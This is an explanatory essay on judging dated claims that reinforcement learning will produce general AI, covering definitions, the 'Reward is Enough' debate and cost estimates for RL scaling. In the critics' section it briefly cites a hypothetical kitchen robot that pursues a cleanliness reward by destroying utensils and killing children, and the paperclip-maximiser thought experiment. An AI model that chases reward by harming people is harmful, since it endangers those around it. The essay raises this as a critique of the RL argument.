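# Weighing claims that reinforcement learning will reach general AI by a given date

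## What a dated claim about reinforcement learning says

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward that grades the result, and adjusts to earn more reward. RL was mostly an academic subject until the 2010s, when companies began using it to build programs that beat the best human players at games. More recently, they have used it to improve the language models behind chatbots. Some researchers and company heads now expect machines to match people across most cognitive work within a few years, with much of the progress coming from RL. Such a machine is usually called general AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a claim that it will or will not arrive by a stated date is a timeline claim.

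A typical timeline claim, such as "RL will reach general AI by 2030", contains at least four predictions. It also uses two terms, "RL" and "general AI", that mean different things to different people.

### How RL works, and its two current forms

One of the first projects at DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought, was to teach a program to play Pong, a video game in which two bats knock a ball back and forth. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory, described the work in a talk at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published. The program received only the 20,000 or so pixels on the screen, not separate data on the ball's position or speed. It could move the bat, and its reward was points. Training made movements that tended to gain points more likely and movements that tended to lose them less likely.

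For months it did not win a single point and lost its games 21–0. Then it won one point, then many, then whole games. This is a common difficulty with RL at the start, because a program that never scores gets almost no signal about which of its moves were better. Once it starts scoring, it can improve quickly. In Breakout, another early video game, DeepMind's program was poor after 100 games, as good as any human after 300 and superhuman after 500, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a profile of Hassabis from October 2026.

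Claims about RL can now refer to two forms of it. The more common form builds on a language model, which developers first pretrain to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of text. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that his one scientific surprise of the past 15 years was that a system could learn language from the internet without having to act in the world. RL comes after pretraining. Sometimes people rate the model's answers, and training pushes it towards the answers they prefer. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program grades the answers instead. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and training makes the steps behind the correct attempts more likely.

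This works best where results are easy to check. In a discussion at Davos in January 2026, which the World Economic Forum transcribed, Hassabis said that coding and mathematics are easier to automate than natural science partly because their output can be checked. Checking a prediction about a chemical compound may require an experiment.

The other form learns mainly from its own experience, with little or no human data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games this way, starting from the rules and playing against itself. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Hassabis pointed to AlphaZero when asked how a model might keep learning after its release. But he added that games are much easier than "the messy real world" and that nobody yet knows whether such techniques will carry over. He hopes to combine them with large pretrained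 models.

Evidence about one form of the claim is weak evidence about the other. When a model already trained on much of the internet learns to solve hard mathematics problems through RL, that is good evidence for RL as a second stage, but weak evidence about whether a system could do without that earlier training.

Two more terms, inference compute and time horizon, come up in almost every argument about dates. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses when it runs, for example to reason for longer before answering. More of it can raise a model's score without further training, so a result credited to RL may partly reflect the computation used during the test. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a five-hour horizon means that the model succeeds on about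 half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, however long the model itself runs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, reports that the evaluation organisation METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. Newer models have since passed that mark. The measure covers the kinds of task in METR's test set, which are largely software tasks, and no particular horizon amounts to general AI.

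### Four claims in one sentence

Taken apart, "RL will reach general AI by 2030" asserts the following:

1. General AI is possible.
2. RL can produce it in principle.
3. RL can produce it at a cost that someone could actually pay.
4. It will do so by the end of 2030.

Each claim presupposes the ones above it, and a reasonable person can stop at any line.

Someone can expect general AI and still doubt that reward alone would produce all its abilities. A long tradition in AI gives each ability its own training goal, such as object recognition for perception or next-word prediction for language. In *Reward is Enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues (2021) propose instead that every ability can be understood as serving the pursuit of reward.

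Accepting that hypothesis does not settle how much time and how many resources would be needed. McGill University lecture slides on the paper list how to maximise reward efficiently as a separate question for RL researchers to solve. Selection for reproductive success produced human minds through blind trial and error, but it took hundreds of millions of years and a planet full of organisms.

An affordable method could still miss the date, because spending more does not remove every delay. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives earlier dates than Hassabis, yet at the same Davos session he named chip manufacture and training time as parts of the process that AI cannot simply speed up. Hassabis's laboratory experiments are another such delay. A person could therefore think that RL will reach general AI on a budget some company can afford, but not until 2037.

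The nesting has a consequence for the numbers. The probability of the whole sentence cannot be higher than the probability of its weakest line, and it equals a product:

P(1 to 4) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts these at 95%, 80%, 60% and 40%. The product is about 18%, so this person thinks the full claim is unlikely, even though they think each line except the last is more likely than not, given the lines before it. The 40% is the chance of meeting the date given that RL is already known to work at an affordable cost. Someone who forgets this and lowers every figure for the same doubt will get a product that is too low.

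If 2030 passes without general AI, the fourth claim is false, but the other three remain as plausible as they were, apart from anything learned about them in the meantime.

### General AI by 2030, by whatever route

"General AI by 2030" is a weaker claim than "RL reaches general AI by 2030", so it should get a probability at least as high, and normally a higher one, partly because another method may get there first. At Davos, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, criticised the industry's concentration on large language models and attributed their success to language being easy (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, the first general AI may look quite different from today's language models with RL on top, and it may or may not use RL.

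It is harder to decide how much credit RL would deserve for general AI. Leading models combine pretraining with RL, and Hassabis told Kantrowitz he was sure that large foundation models (broad pretrained models, of which language models are the best-known kind) would be a key component of any final AGI system. He was unsure only whether they would be the sole component, and he leaned towards needing one or two further breakthroughs. On that view, general AI would come from a combination of methods, so the question of whether RL "reached" it may have no clear answer.

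A removal test gives some evidence of RL's contribution. Developers can keep a copy of the model from before RL, and evaluators can give it the same examination as the finished model. If the copy fails and the finished model passes, RL was necessary. Pretraining was probably necessary too, so the test cannot show which was the main cause. If the pretraining text includes material written by earlier models that had been through RL, the copy also already contains some of RL's effect.

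Amodei told the Davos audience that he expected models good at coding and AI research to help build the next generation, which would speed up development. A model trained with RL might therefore help invent a successor that depends little on RL, which would make it even harder to say how much credit RL deserves.

The probability of a dated claim about RL can depend heavily on the rule for crediting RL. Suppose someone gives general AI by 2030 a probability of 30%, made up of 5 points for futures in which RL plays no serious part, 10 for futures in which it is clearly the decisive cause, and 15 for futures in which RL is mixed with other methods and informed people still disagree about whether it was decisive. They should then give "RL reaches general AI by 2030" a probability of 10% if RL must be the decisive cause, and 25% if it need only be an essential ingredient, even though their expectations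 about the world are the same.

### How the definition moves the date

In this report, general AI means a system that matches people across most cognitive work. Forecasters use many other definitions, many of which Sarma and colleagues collect. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of most economically valuable work. Some forecasting models require a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is much harder than matching typical ones. Another approach, borrowed from psychological testing, scores systems on ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on society, which must be as large as that of the Industrial Revolution, rather than by its ability.

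The most striking effect of wording in the RAND review comes from a single 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, by 2047. For the "full automation of labour", the median was 2116, which is 69 years later.

Sarma and colleagues explain the gap in two ways. They describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, and elsewhere they cite the gap as an example of how a question's framing changes the answer. The second explanation seems safer, because a machine that outperformed people at every task would also outperform them at the tasks that make up every job. Much of the 69-year gap therefore probably comes from what the wording brings to mind. The review is also a little loose with its definitions. Its text, which language models mostly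 drafted and human researchers checked, elsewhere defines high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most professions as well as a typical human, a much lower bar than outperforming people at everything.

Predicted dates for AGI tend to be earlier when the definition is easier to meet. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's median forecast in early 2026 was about 2033, under criteria that Sarma and colleagues judge easier to meet than many common definitions. They also distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

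In 2026, Hassabis gave two dates for AGI that seem to conflict. In January, he told Kantrowitz that AGI means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all". It would have to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and start a new genre of art. He also included physical intelligence, with elite athletes as the standard. "I think we're five to ten years away from that," he said, which means 2031 to 2036. At Stanford in May, he said AGI was only a few years off, around 2030 "plus or minus a year". (The automated transcript garbles the year as "20, 30".) This time he described it only as the next version of "really general artificial intelligence".

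Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, compares the two statements in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026). He shares the strict January definition and denies that AGI will come this decade.

Hassabis changed his mind less than the pairing suggests. He and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had already said "around 2030" in May 2025, according to Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025). On the Davos panel in January 2026, the moderator reminded Hassabis of his earlier forecast of a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade, and he answered that he was "still on the same kind of timeline". In the week of the Stanford talk, he again said around 2030, with 2029 now possible, in an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Only the "five to ten years" answer differs, and it came with the most demanding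 definition, which included bodily skill. His definition probably changed more than his forecast did, though this is an inference, and people answering questions on a stage do not choose their ranges with much care. Hassabis also told Axios that he had picked some of his words to be provocative, so that governments and economists would prepare. He was talking about phrases such as "foothills of the singularity", but the motive may also be relevant to his dates.

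By October he had changed his forecast again. According to the profile in Mint, he expected AGI within two to three years, so between late 2028 and late 2029. Earlier in 2026 he had expected it within three to five years. The profile still defines AGI as the full cognitive range of the human brain. This looks like a real revision of the forecast, although the profile's wording of the definition does not mention physical skill.

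### A version that someone could judge

Hassabis has suggested a pass-or-fail criterion, which he calls the Einstein Test. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes it as training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (Exame, 2026) gives a cut-off of 1901 and Einstein's discoveries of 1905 as the target. Either version would be hard to fake. But the test cannot be run on a model trained on modern physics, so someone would have to train a separate one on old texts. A pass would also show exceptional ability in only one area, while general AI requires ability across many.

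A claim about most cognitive work needs a broader examination. The following wording would do:

> By 31 December 2030, a single AI system will match or beat the median experienced professional in at least 80 of 100 listed occupations whose work a person can do at a computer. The version of that system from before its RL training will fail that standard.

A panel independent of the developers would publish the occupations, tasks and grading rules in advance, and graders would not know whether a person or a machine had done the work. The system's inference compute for a task could cost no more than the professional's fee, since otherwise a developer could pass by paying for enormous amounts of reasoning. The claim needs no limit on training costs, because they will already have been paid if the system exists. The panel would have until the end of 2031 to finish testing, and if nobody ran the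 test, the claim would be void rather than false.

The figure of 80 is a choice, and a forecaster who prefers 95 should expect a later date. In the second sentence, RL is an essential ingredient, which fits the form that builds on a pretrained model. Someone who means learning from experience alone would replace that sentence with a requirement that the system was trained by RL, without human-written text or recordings of human behaviour. Any system that met this stricter condition would also meet the original one, so the stricter claim cannot be more likely.

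## Whether reinforcement learning could be enough, and at what cost

In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then at DeepMind, published *Reward is Enough*, the best-known argument that RL can produce general AI in principle. The paper combines a hypothesis about what intelligence is with a conjecture about how to build it, but doesn't estimate what building it would cost. Most of the evidence on cost is more recent and comes from language models, which are rather different from the kind of system the four researchers had in mind.

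### The argument of "Reward is enough"

Silver and his co-authors start from the claim that a single numerical reward, added up over time, can express a wide variety of goals, even vague ones. For example, a person who cannot define a clean kitchen can still look in from time to time and give it a score.

The argument depends mostly on the next premise, that in a complicated enough world even a simple goal demands many abilities. A squirrel that only has to avoid hunger must recognise good nuts, collect them, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the spot. The most extreme example is an agent that earns one point for every round pebble it collects. A mediocre agent would pick pebbles up off the ground, but a very good one might have to find pebble beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone and perhaps found a company.

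If that is right, a system that is good enough at collecting pebbles will have acquired language, perception and social skill without a separate training goal for each. The choice of reward would not matter much, since many different rewards would require much the same abilities.

All of this describes what a successful system would be like, however it came about. The conjecture is that a system can become successful by trial and error. The main evidence is AlphaZero's success at board games. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems. AlphaZero became strong at all three, and played some opening sequences that were new to human players, with only a reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game. The four researchers also cite video games and robotic grasping, and they admit that all these settings are far narrower than the natural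 world.

The hypothesis makes a weaker claim than the word "enough" suggests. It allows for innate knowledge, and it allows a learner to predict what it will observe or to watch others, as long as this helps it earn reward. A system that picked up some of its skills through prediction would therefore not be a counterexample. The paper does deny that a fixed body of data could be enough by itself. For example, a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester.

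### What the critics object to

Herbert Roitblat, a cognitive scientist, argues in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that the hypothesis is so vague that it hardly means anything. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures that achievement by reward, and then explains intelligence by the pursuit of reward. Roitblat compares this to the doctor in Molière who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

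The hypothesis's definitions are circular, but its claim that separate training goals are unnecessary does not depend on them. That claim is hard to disprove. If an agent trained on a single reward never learned to speak, a defender could answer that its environment was too simple, its learning method too weak, or its training too short. Any of these answers might be true, but if every failure can be explained this way, successes do not support the claim very strongly.

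Roitblat also objects that reward can only select among behaviors a system already has, not create new ones. A mouse thrown into a cave, for example, does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a representation of the board and a method of searching through possible moves, so it never had to identify its task as a game. In his view, a general intelligence would have to frame its problems for itself.

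He is right about how much AlphaZero's designers supplied. (DeepMind's later MuZero learned to plan without being given the rules, though people still chose the games and decided what counted as winning.) But his claim about creation goes too far. The elementary actions are fixed in advance, but a program can combine them in new ways. One that can only place a stone on one of 361 points can still play an opening that nobody has played before, and a language model can in principle produce any text at all. Finding a good sequence among an astronomical number of bad ones is difficult, which is why DeepMind's Pong program lost for months before it scored. His objection is therefore mostly about how much trial and error reinforcement learning needs.

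In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) object to using a single number as the reward, because intelligent creatures balance conflicting goals, such as food, safety and company. Silver and his co-authors had already argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of several goals, but a weighted combination rules out some sensible choices.

A hypothetical delivery robot can drive in three ways. The fast way scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the careful way scores 0 and 10, and the balanced way scores 4 and 4. If speed has weight *w* and safety has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the two extremes always gets at least 5, so a robot that picks the highest total will never choose the balanced way, even if its owner cares most about avoiding a very low score on either count.

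This shows a limit of weighted sums, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. An owner who knows that preference can set the reward equal to the lower of the two scores. The reward is still a single number, and the balanced way now wins by 4 to 0. Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger argument when they add that preferences change, and that a system which tracks its objectives separately can adapt when they do. They also consider whether an agent with a single reward might develop several internal objectives of its own, but they answer that it is more practical to build them in, which is engineering advice and doesn't rule out the possibility.

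They also think the pebble collector is dangerous. It closely resembles the machine in a well-known thought experiment that is built to make paperclips and pursues that aim without limit. This is a serious objection to building such a system, but it should not lower anyone's probability that RL can reach general AI, because a dangerous system can still be intelligent.

In *Reward is not enough* (2022), Vacslav Glukhov, who works on AI at the bank JPMorgan Chase, disputes the claim that pursuing reward would lead an agent to develop the abilities it needs. Another example in the 2021 paper is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which would supposedly have to learn, among other things, to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov points out that the robot could also destroy the utensils and kill the children. It cannot learn by trial and error that killing is wrong, so people would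 have to give it that rule beforehand.

A robot that did this would still need considerable abilities, so the example does not completely separate reward from intelligence. But it exposes a gap in the argument, because an agent learns the abilities it needs for the easiest way to get reward, and that way may not require language or social skill. The pebble collector might likewise settle for a simple method that works fairly well. The argument therefore requires an environment that is rich and has no shortcuts, and someone has to design an artificial environment to meet both conditions.

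Glukhov's examples from economics are weaker. He argues that the typical innovator can expect little or no reward and that many criminals would earn more in legal work, so reward does not explain what people do. A defender can say that people also pursue rewards such as fulfilment or a sense of calling. But a defender who adds a new reward whenever behaviour doesn't fit has conceded Roitblat's complaint about vagueness.

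None of these critics rules out a modest version of the hypothesis, that a strong enough learner, with suitable built-in structure, a rich enough environment and enough time, could become generally intelligent by pursuing reward. But nobody has quantified how strong the learner must be, how rich the environment or how long the process would take. *Reward is Enough* explicitly offers no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, meaning how much experience a system needs in order to learn, and predicts that the rate of learning will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the learner's built-in assumptions. The modest version could be true even if the process took three million years, so it doesn't support a forecast of 2030 over one of 2130.

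### Silver's present bet

Silver has since committed his career to a strong version of the idea. In April 2025 he and Sutton published a paper on what they called the "Era of Experience". They called for AI developers to move from training on human knowledge to building agents that keep learning from their own experience over months or years, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. They predicted that experience would become the main source of improvement and ultimately far exceed the human data used to train current systems, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*.

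Silver then left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that intends to build superintelligence through RL. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. This was Europe's largest seed round (a company's first major investment) at the time. Three of the "cofounders" who joined later that year had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. In Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, one of the investors describes the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." The British government's Sovereign AI (2026) also backed the company.

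The money shows conviction, but it is weak evidence that the approach will work. If investors think the company would be worth $1 trillion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, a $5 billion valuation makes sense even if they see only a 0.5% chance of success, ignoring later share sales and the wait for a return. Silver's own decision is stronger evidence, since few people know RL better and he gave up a senior post. But he already held this view in 2021, so his decision is not independent evidence for it. The prediction that experience will *ultimately* overtake human data also has no date attached.

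### Ord's estimate of the cost

The best public figures on the cost of RL are for its other form, RL with verifiable rewards. In November 2025, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, used them in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* to argue that this form would soon become too expensive to push much further. He worked from charts that AI companies had published, and his calculation is simple enough to follow step by step.

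It begins with two charts that OpenAI released with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, one against the compute used for RL training and the other against the compute used for inference. The compute scales are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor, and on both charts the points lie close to a straight line.

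A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is therefore roughly half as steep, and RL needs twice as many tenfold increases to achieve the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in inference compute (100x) but four in RL compute (10,000x). Put generally, the required increase in RL is the square of the equivalent increase in inference compute:

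RL factor = (inference factor)²

Ord checked both slopes against other data. For inference, the climb from 20% to 80% with 100 times more compute also appears in Epoch AI's data on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and in the scores of many OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a visual puzzle test. For RL, a chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, shows the score on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL training. OpenAI's charts also show o3, which had about ten times as much RL training as o1, matching o1's performance with about a third of the tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). This is consistent with the two slopes, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2.

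These checks vary in strength. The 10,000x figure is a round number, and the end points of the charts, taken literally, give about 4,300x for o1 and 7,400x for o3, but this makes little difference to the conclusion. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is hardly a test, because Ord has no separate figure for how much RL GPT-5 received. He says only that GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens, which would fit a further tenfold increase in RL.

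GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the model before. Ord uses an estimate from two earlier studies that matching 100 times more training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Squaring 1,000 gives a million, so a gain the size of one GPT generation would take about a million times more RL compute.

| Gain | More pretraining | More inference compute | More RL compute |
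|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to o3 | not estimated | 3x | 10x |
| 20% to 80% on AIME | not estimated | 100x | 10,000x |
| One GPT generation | 100x | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |

The bottom row is the least certain, because it multiplies one rough estimate by another. One of the two earlier studies, by Andy Jones, measured the trade-off between training and inference in board games, and the trade-off could be quite different for language models doing office work. Ord calls the figure an educated guess.

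RL may be so inefficient because it gives a model little feedback. In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every word, whereas in RL with verifiable rewards it may write thousands of words and then learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of computation.

Ord argues that RL produced such rapid gains in 2024 and 2025 because spending on it started from almost nothing. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, ten times more RL adds 10%, and the total cost rises by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, multiplying RL by a factor *f* multiplies the total cost by (1 + *f*)/2, so ten times more RL makes training 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that xAI had already reached that point, and Ord thought that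 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

A millionfold increase from there is not feasible. Ord calculated that xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 chips in its data centre with five data centres of the same size, and then use five years of the world's electricity. He expected that another 10 or 100 times more RL might bring one or two further jumps in reasoning, and that cheap scaling would then end. After that, companies could still improve results with more inference compute, but they would have to pay for it every time someone used the model.

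This is weak evidence about how Ineffable Intelligence will do. The company isn't starting from a pretrained model, so no one can assume that its curve will have the same slope as o1's. It might do much better, because an agent in a simulated world can receive rewards far more often than once per answer, or much worse, because the agent has to learn from scratch what language models learn from human text.

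### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* in reply to Ord. The reply accepts much of his analysis, including that more inference compute is often cheaper than more RL for improving results on tasks a model can already solve. It disputes how steep the cost of RL is and how long high inference costs will last.

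It says the RL data are thin because Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts whose numbers OpenAI had removed. This is a little unfair, because he found a version of the o1 chart that marked the relative amounts of compute, which are all his method needs. But the RL curves do come from only one company and one mathematics competition.

The more important criticism is that better methods can make the curve steeper. The reply cites an experiment in which an improved RL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. It adds that OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL in 2024, when RL was a small part of its costs, and has probably become more efficient since.

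Ord's conclusion is extremely sensitive to the RL slope. In his calculation, matching the gain from 1,000 times more inference compute takes a million times more RL because the RL slope is half the inference slope. If the RL slope doubled, the two slopes would be equal, and 1,000 times more RL would be enough. Starting from the point where RL and pretraining cost the same, one GPT-sized gain would then make training about 500 times as expensive. That is still an enormous sum, but it is a thousandth of the original estimate. The whole difference comes from changing one number, which nobody outside the companies has measured for current models.

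*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and colleagues, is the largest open study of such curves. They used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to compare RL recipes, and fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises and then levels off, to the results of each. Some choices changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling, while others changed the ceiling. In a single run of 100,000 hours, the model's performance stayed close to the curve they had predicted from its early stages. Their results support Epoch AI's point that the recipe matters. They are less encouraging about simply using more compute, because it improves performance very little near the top of an S-curve. Ord also assumes that the straight lines he measured are the middle of such a curve.

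Epoch AI estimates that the inference cost of reaching a *fixed* level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, or about five a year. Hardware improved, models learned to reason more briefly, and developers trained smaller models to imitate larger ones. According to the reply, the trend may look better than it is, because the smaller models do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

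If the trend holds, a general AI that is too expensive at first would become affordable later. Suppose the first one costs 100 times more to run than anyone would pay for its work. It would become affordable after two years if prices fell tenfold each year, and after nearly three if they fell fivefold. That delay matters for a claim about 2030, especially one that requires the system to cost no more than a human professional. But falling prices only make capabilities that models already have more affordable, and do not show that RL can produce general AI.

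### New abilities or more reliable old ones

The cost of RL also depends on what it does to a pretrained model. If RL can only make the model better at using what it already knows, pretraining limits what RL can achieve, and spending more on RL alone will eventually stop improving the model. If RL can create abilities the pretrained model lacked, it could go further.

Researchers usually test this by allowing many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

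1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A base model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If RL raises its success rate to 60%, the model seems much better to anyone who asks it once, although the base model could already find the solution given enough attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL in this way on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given many attempts. The RL models had become more reliable on many problems but had lost the ability to solve some that the base model solved occasionally, probably because RL had made their answers less varied.

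In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia trained for much longer and got a different result. They gave a small model of 1.5 billion parameters more than 2,000 steps of RL on a wide mix of problems, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original failed however many attempts it had. The largest gains came where the original had been weakest. However, the original had already learned from the answers of a larger model that had been through RL, so the experiment shows that long RL can add to such a model, but is weaker evidence about RL applied directly after pretraining.

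Evidence from the leading models is also mixed. Ord compares Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its probable base model, Sonnet 3.6, and finds that RL made only a modest difference when both used the same number of tokens. Most of the gain came from the newer model's ability to make good use of answers about 30 times longer. Epoch AI agrees about the longer answers, but says RL also lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference compute, including many of the longer tasks in METR's test set.

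These findings conflict less than they seem to. If a task has 20 steps and every step must go right, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete the task less than once in a thousand attempts. If RL raises that rate to 98%, the model will complete the task about two times in three. RL can therefore create a new ability to complete the whole task while only making the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

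The whole task matters more for forecasting general AI, because employers pay for finished work and can rarely pick the one good attempt out of hundreds. So even if Yue and colleagues are right about today's methods, RL could contribute a great deal to general AI. But their result makes it less likely that RL could do so with a weak base model, since a model that never succeeds at a step gets no reward from which to learn it.

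### What progress since 2025 shows

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The highest score rose from 150 in August 2025, for OpenAI's GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, for its GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI gives as the trend since 2024. The scale's units are arbitrary, but the rate of progress has clearly not fallen sharply since Ord's article.

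It would be premature to count this against Ord, since he allowed for another jump or two from RL, and his article and GPT-6 Astra are less than a year apart. The steady rise is some evidence against his broader suggestion that companies might be losing the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence. But that suggestion also rested on the view that scaling up pretraining had stopped producing progress, and the most surprising evidence of 2026 is about pretraining.

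OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports the log-perplexity of the company's models before RL. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster.

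The slow period is fairly good evidence for RL. At 0.022 a year, the total fall between 2022 and early 2026 is about 0.08, which is no more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On this measure, OpenAI's base models seem to have improved very little in the three years after GPT-4. Its finished models improved enormously over the same years, so much of the gain probably came after pretraining, and RL and longer reasoning are the obvious candidates.

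For 2026 the inference is much weaker, because base models began to improve quickly at the same time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives most of the credit to pretraining and describes RL as one of several ways to bring out abilities already latent in the model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports him as saying that OpenAI's systems began to produce important new results in mathematics after an upgrade to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. This fits his view but does not separate the effects of pretraining and RL, since RL also achieves more with a better base model. He also has to explain why abilities grew in the years when log-perplexity hardly changed.

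The measurements are limited because OpenAI took the test text from its own code, so scores could improve faster than general ability if newer models train on more material of that kind. Pretraining can also improve without more spending on it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR commentator who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from using computation more efficiently.

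RL may also have contributed indirectly. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the faster fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, but partly to automation, and says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. If the systems that did this work owed their skill to RL, some of the progress in pretraining is also due to RL.

A rising score therefore cannot show that more RL compute caused the rise. To test this, a company would have to train copies of one base model with different amounts of RL, then test them all with the same number of tokens on many kinds of work. The o1 and o3 training curves come closest to this, but they cover only a mathematics competition. As of November 2025, Ord knew of none that OpenAI had released for any other benchmark.

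## Whether deep uncertainty can be expressed as a probability

Estimates of how far reinforcement learning can go are based on little data, yet people who know this still give a percentage chance that general AI will arrive by 2030. Some critics think they should stop, because a percentage implies knowledge that nobody has. Others reply that anyone with a view on 2030 already has a rough percentage in mind and might as well state it.

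### Dice, elections and general AI

Each face of a fair die has a one in six chance of coming up, and anyone can check this by rolling the die a few thousand times. The odds in an election are harder to work out because it happens only once. A forecaster can still use polls, the size of past polling errors and the results of similar elections to reach a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Two competent forecasters may say 60% and 70%, but they largely agree on what counts as evidence and how to combine it. Under deep uncertainty, people neither know nor agree on the right model of the process, so they have no shared way to work out the odds.

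The claim that RL will reach general AI by 2030 is a case of deep uncertainty. Ord extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart, while Khatri and colleagues fit a curve that levels off. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites other researchers who hold that current AI methods cannot produce general intelligence. If they are right, the slope of the RL curve is irrelevant to the date. More data might not resolve the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, even when they share a definition of general AI.

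Parts of the claim are easier to forecast than the whole. Khatri and colleagues predicted the results of a very long training run from its early stages. But there is no agreed way to infer competence in 80 occupations from a score on mathematics problems.

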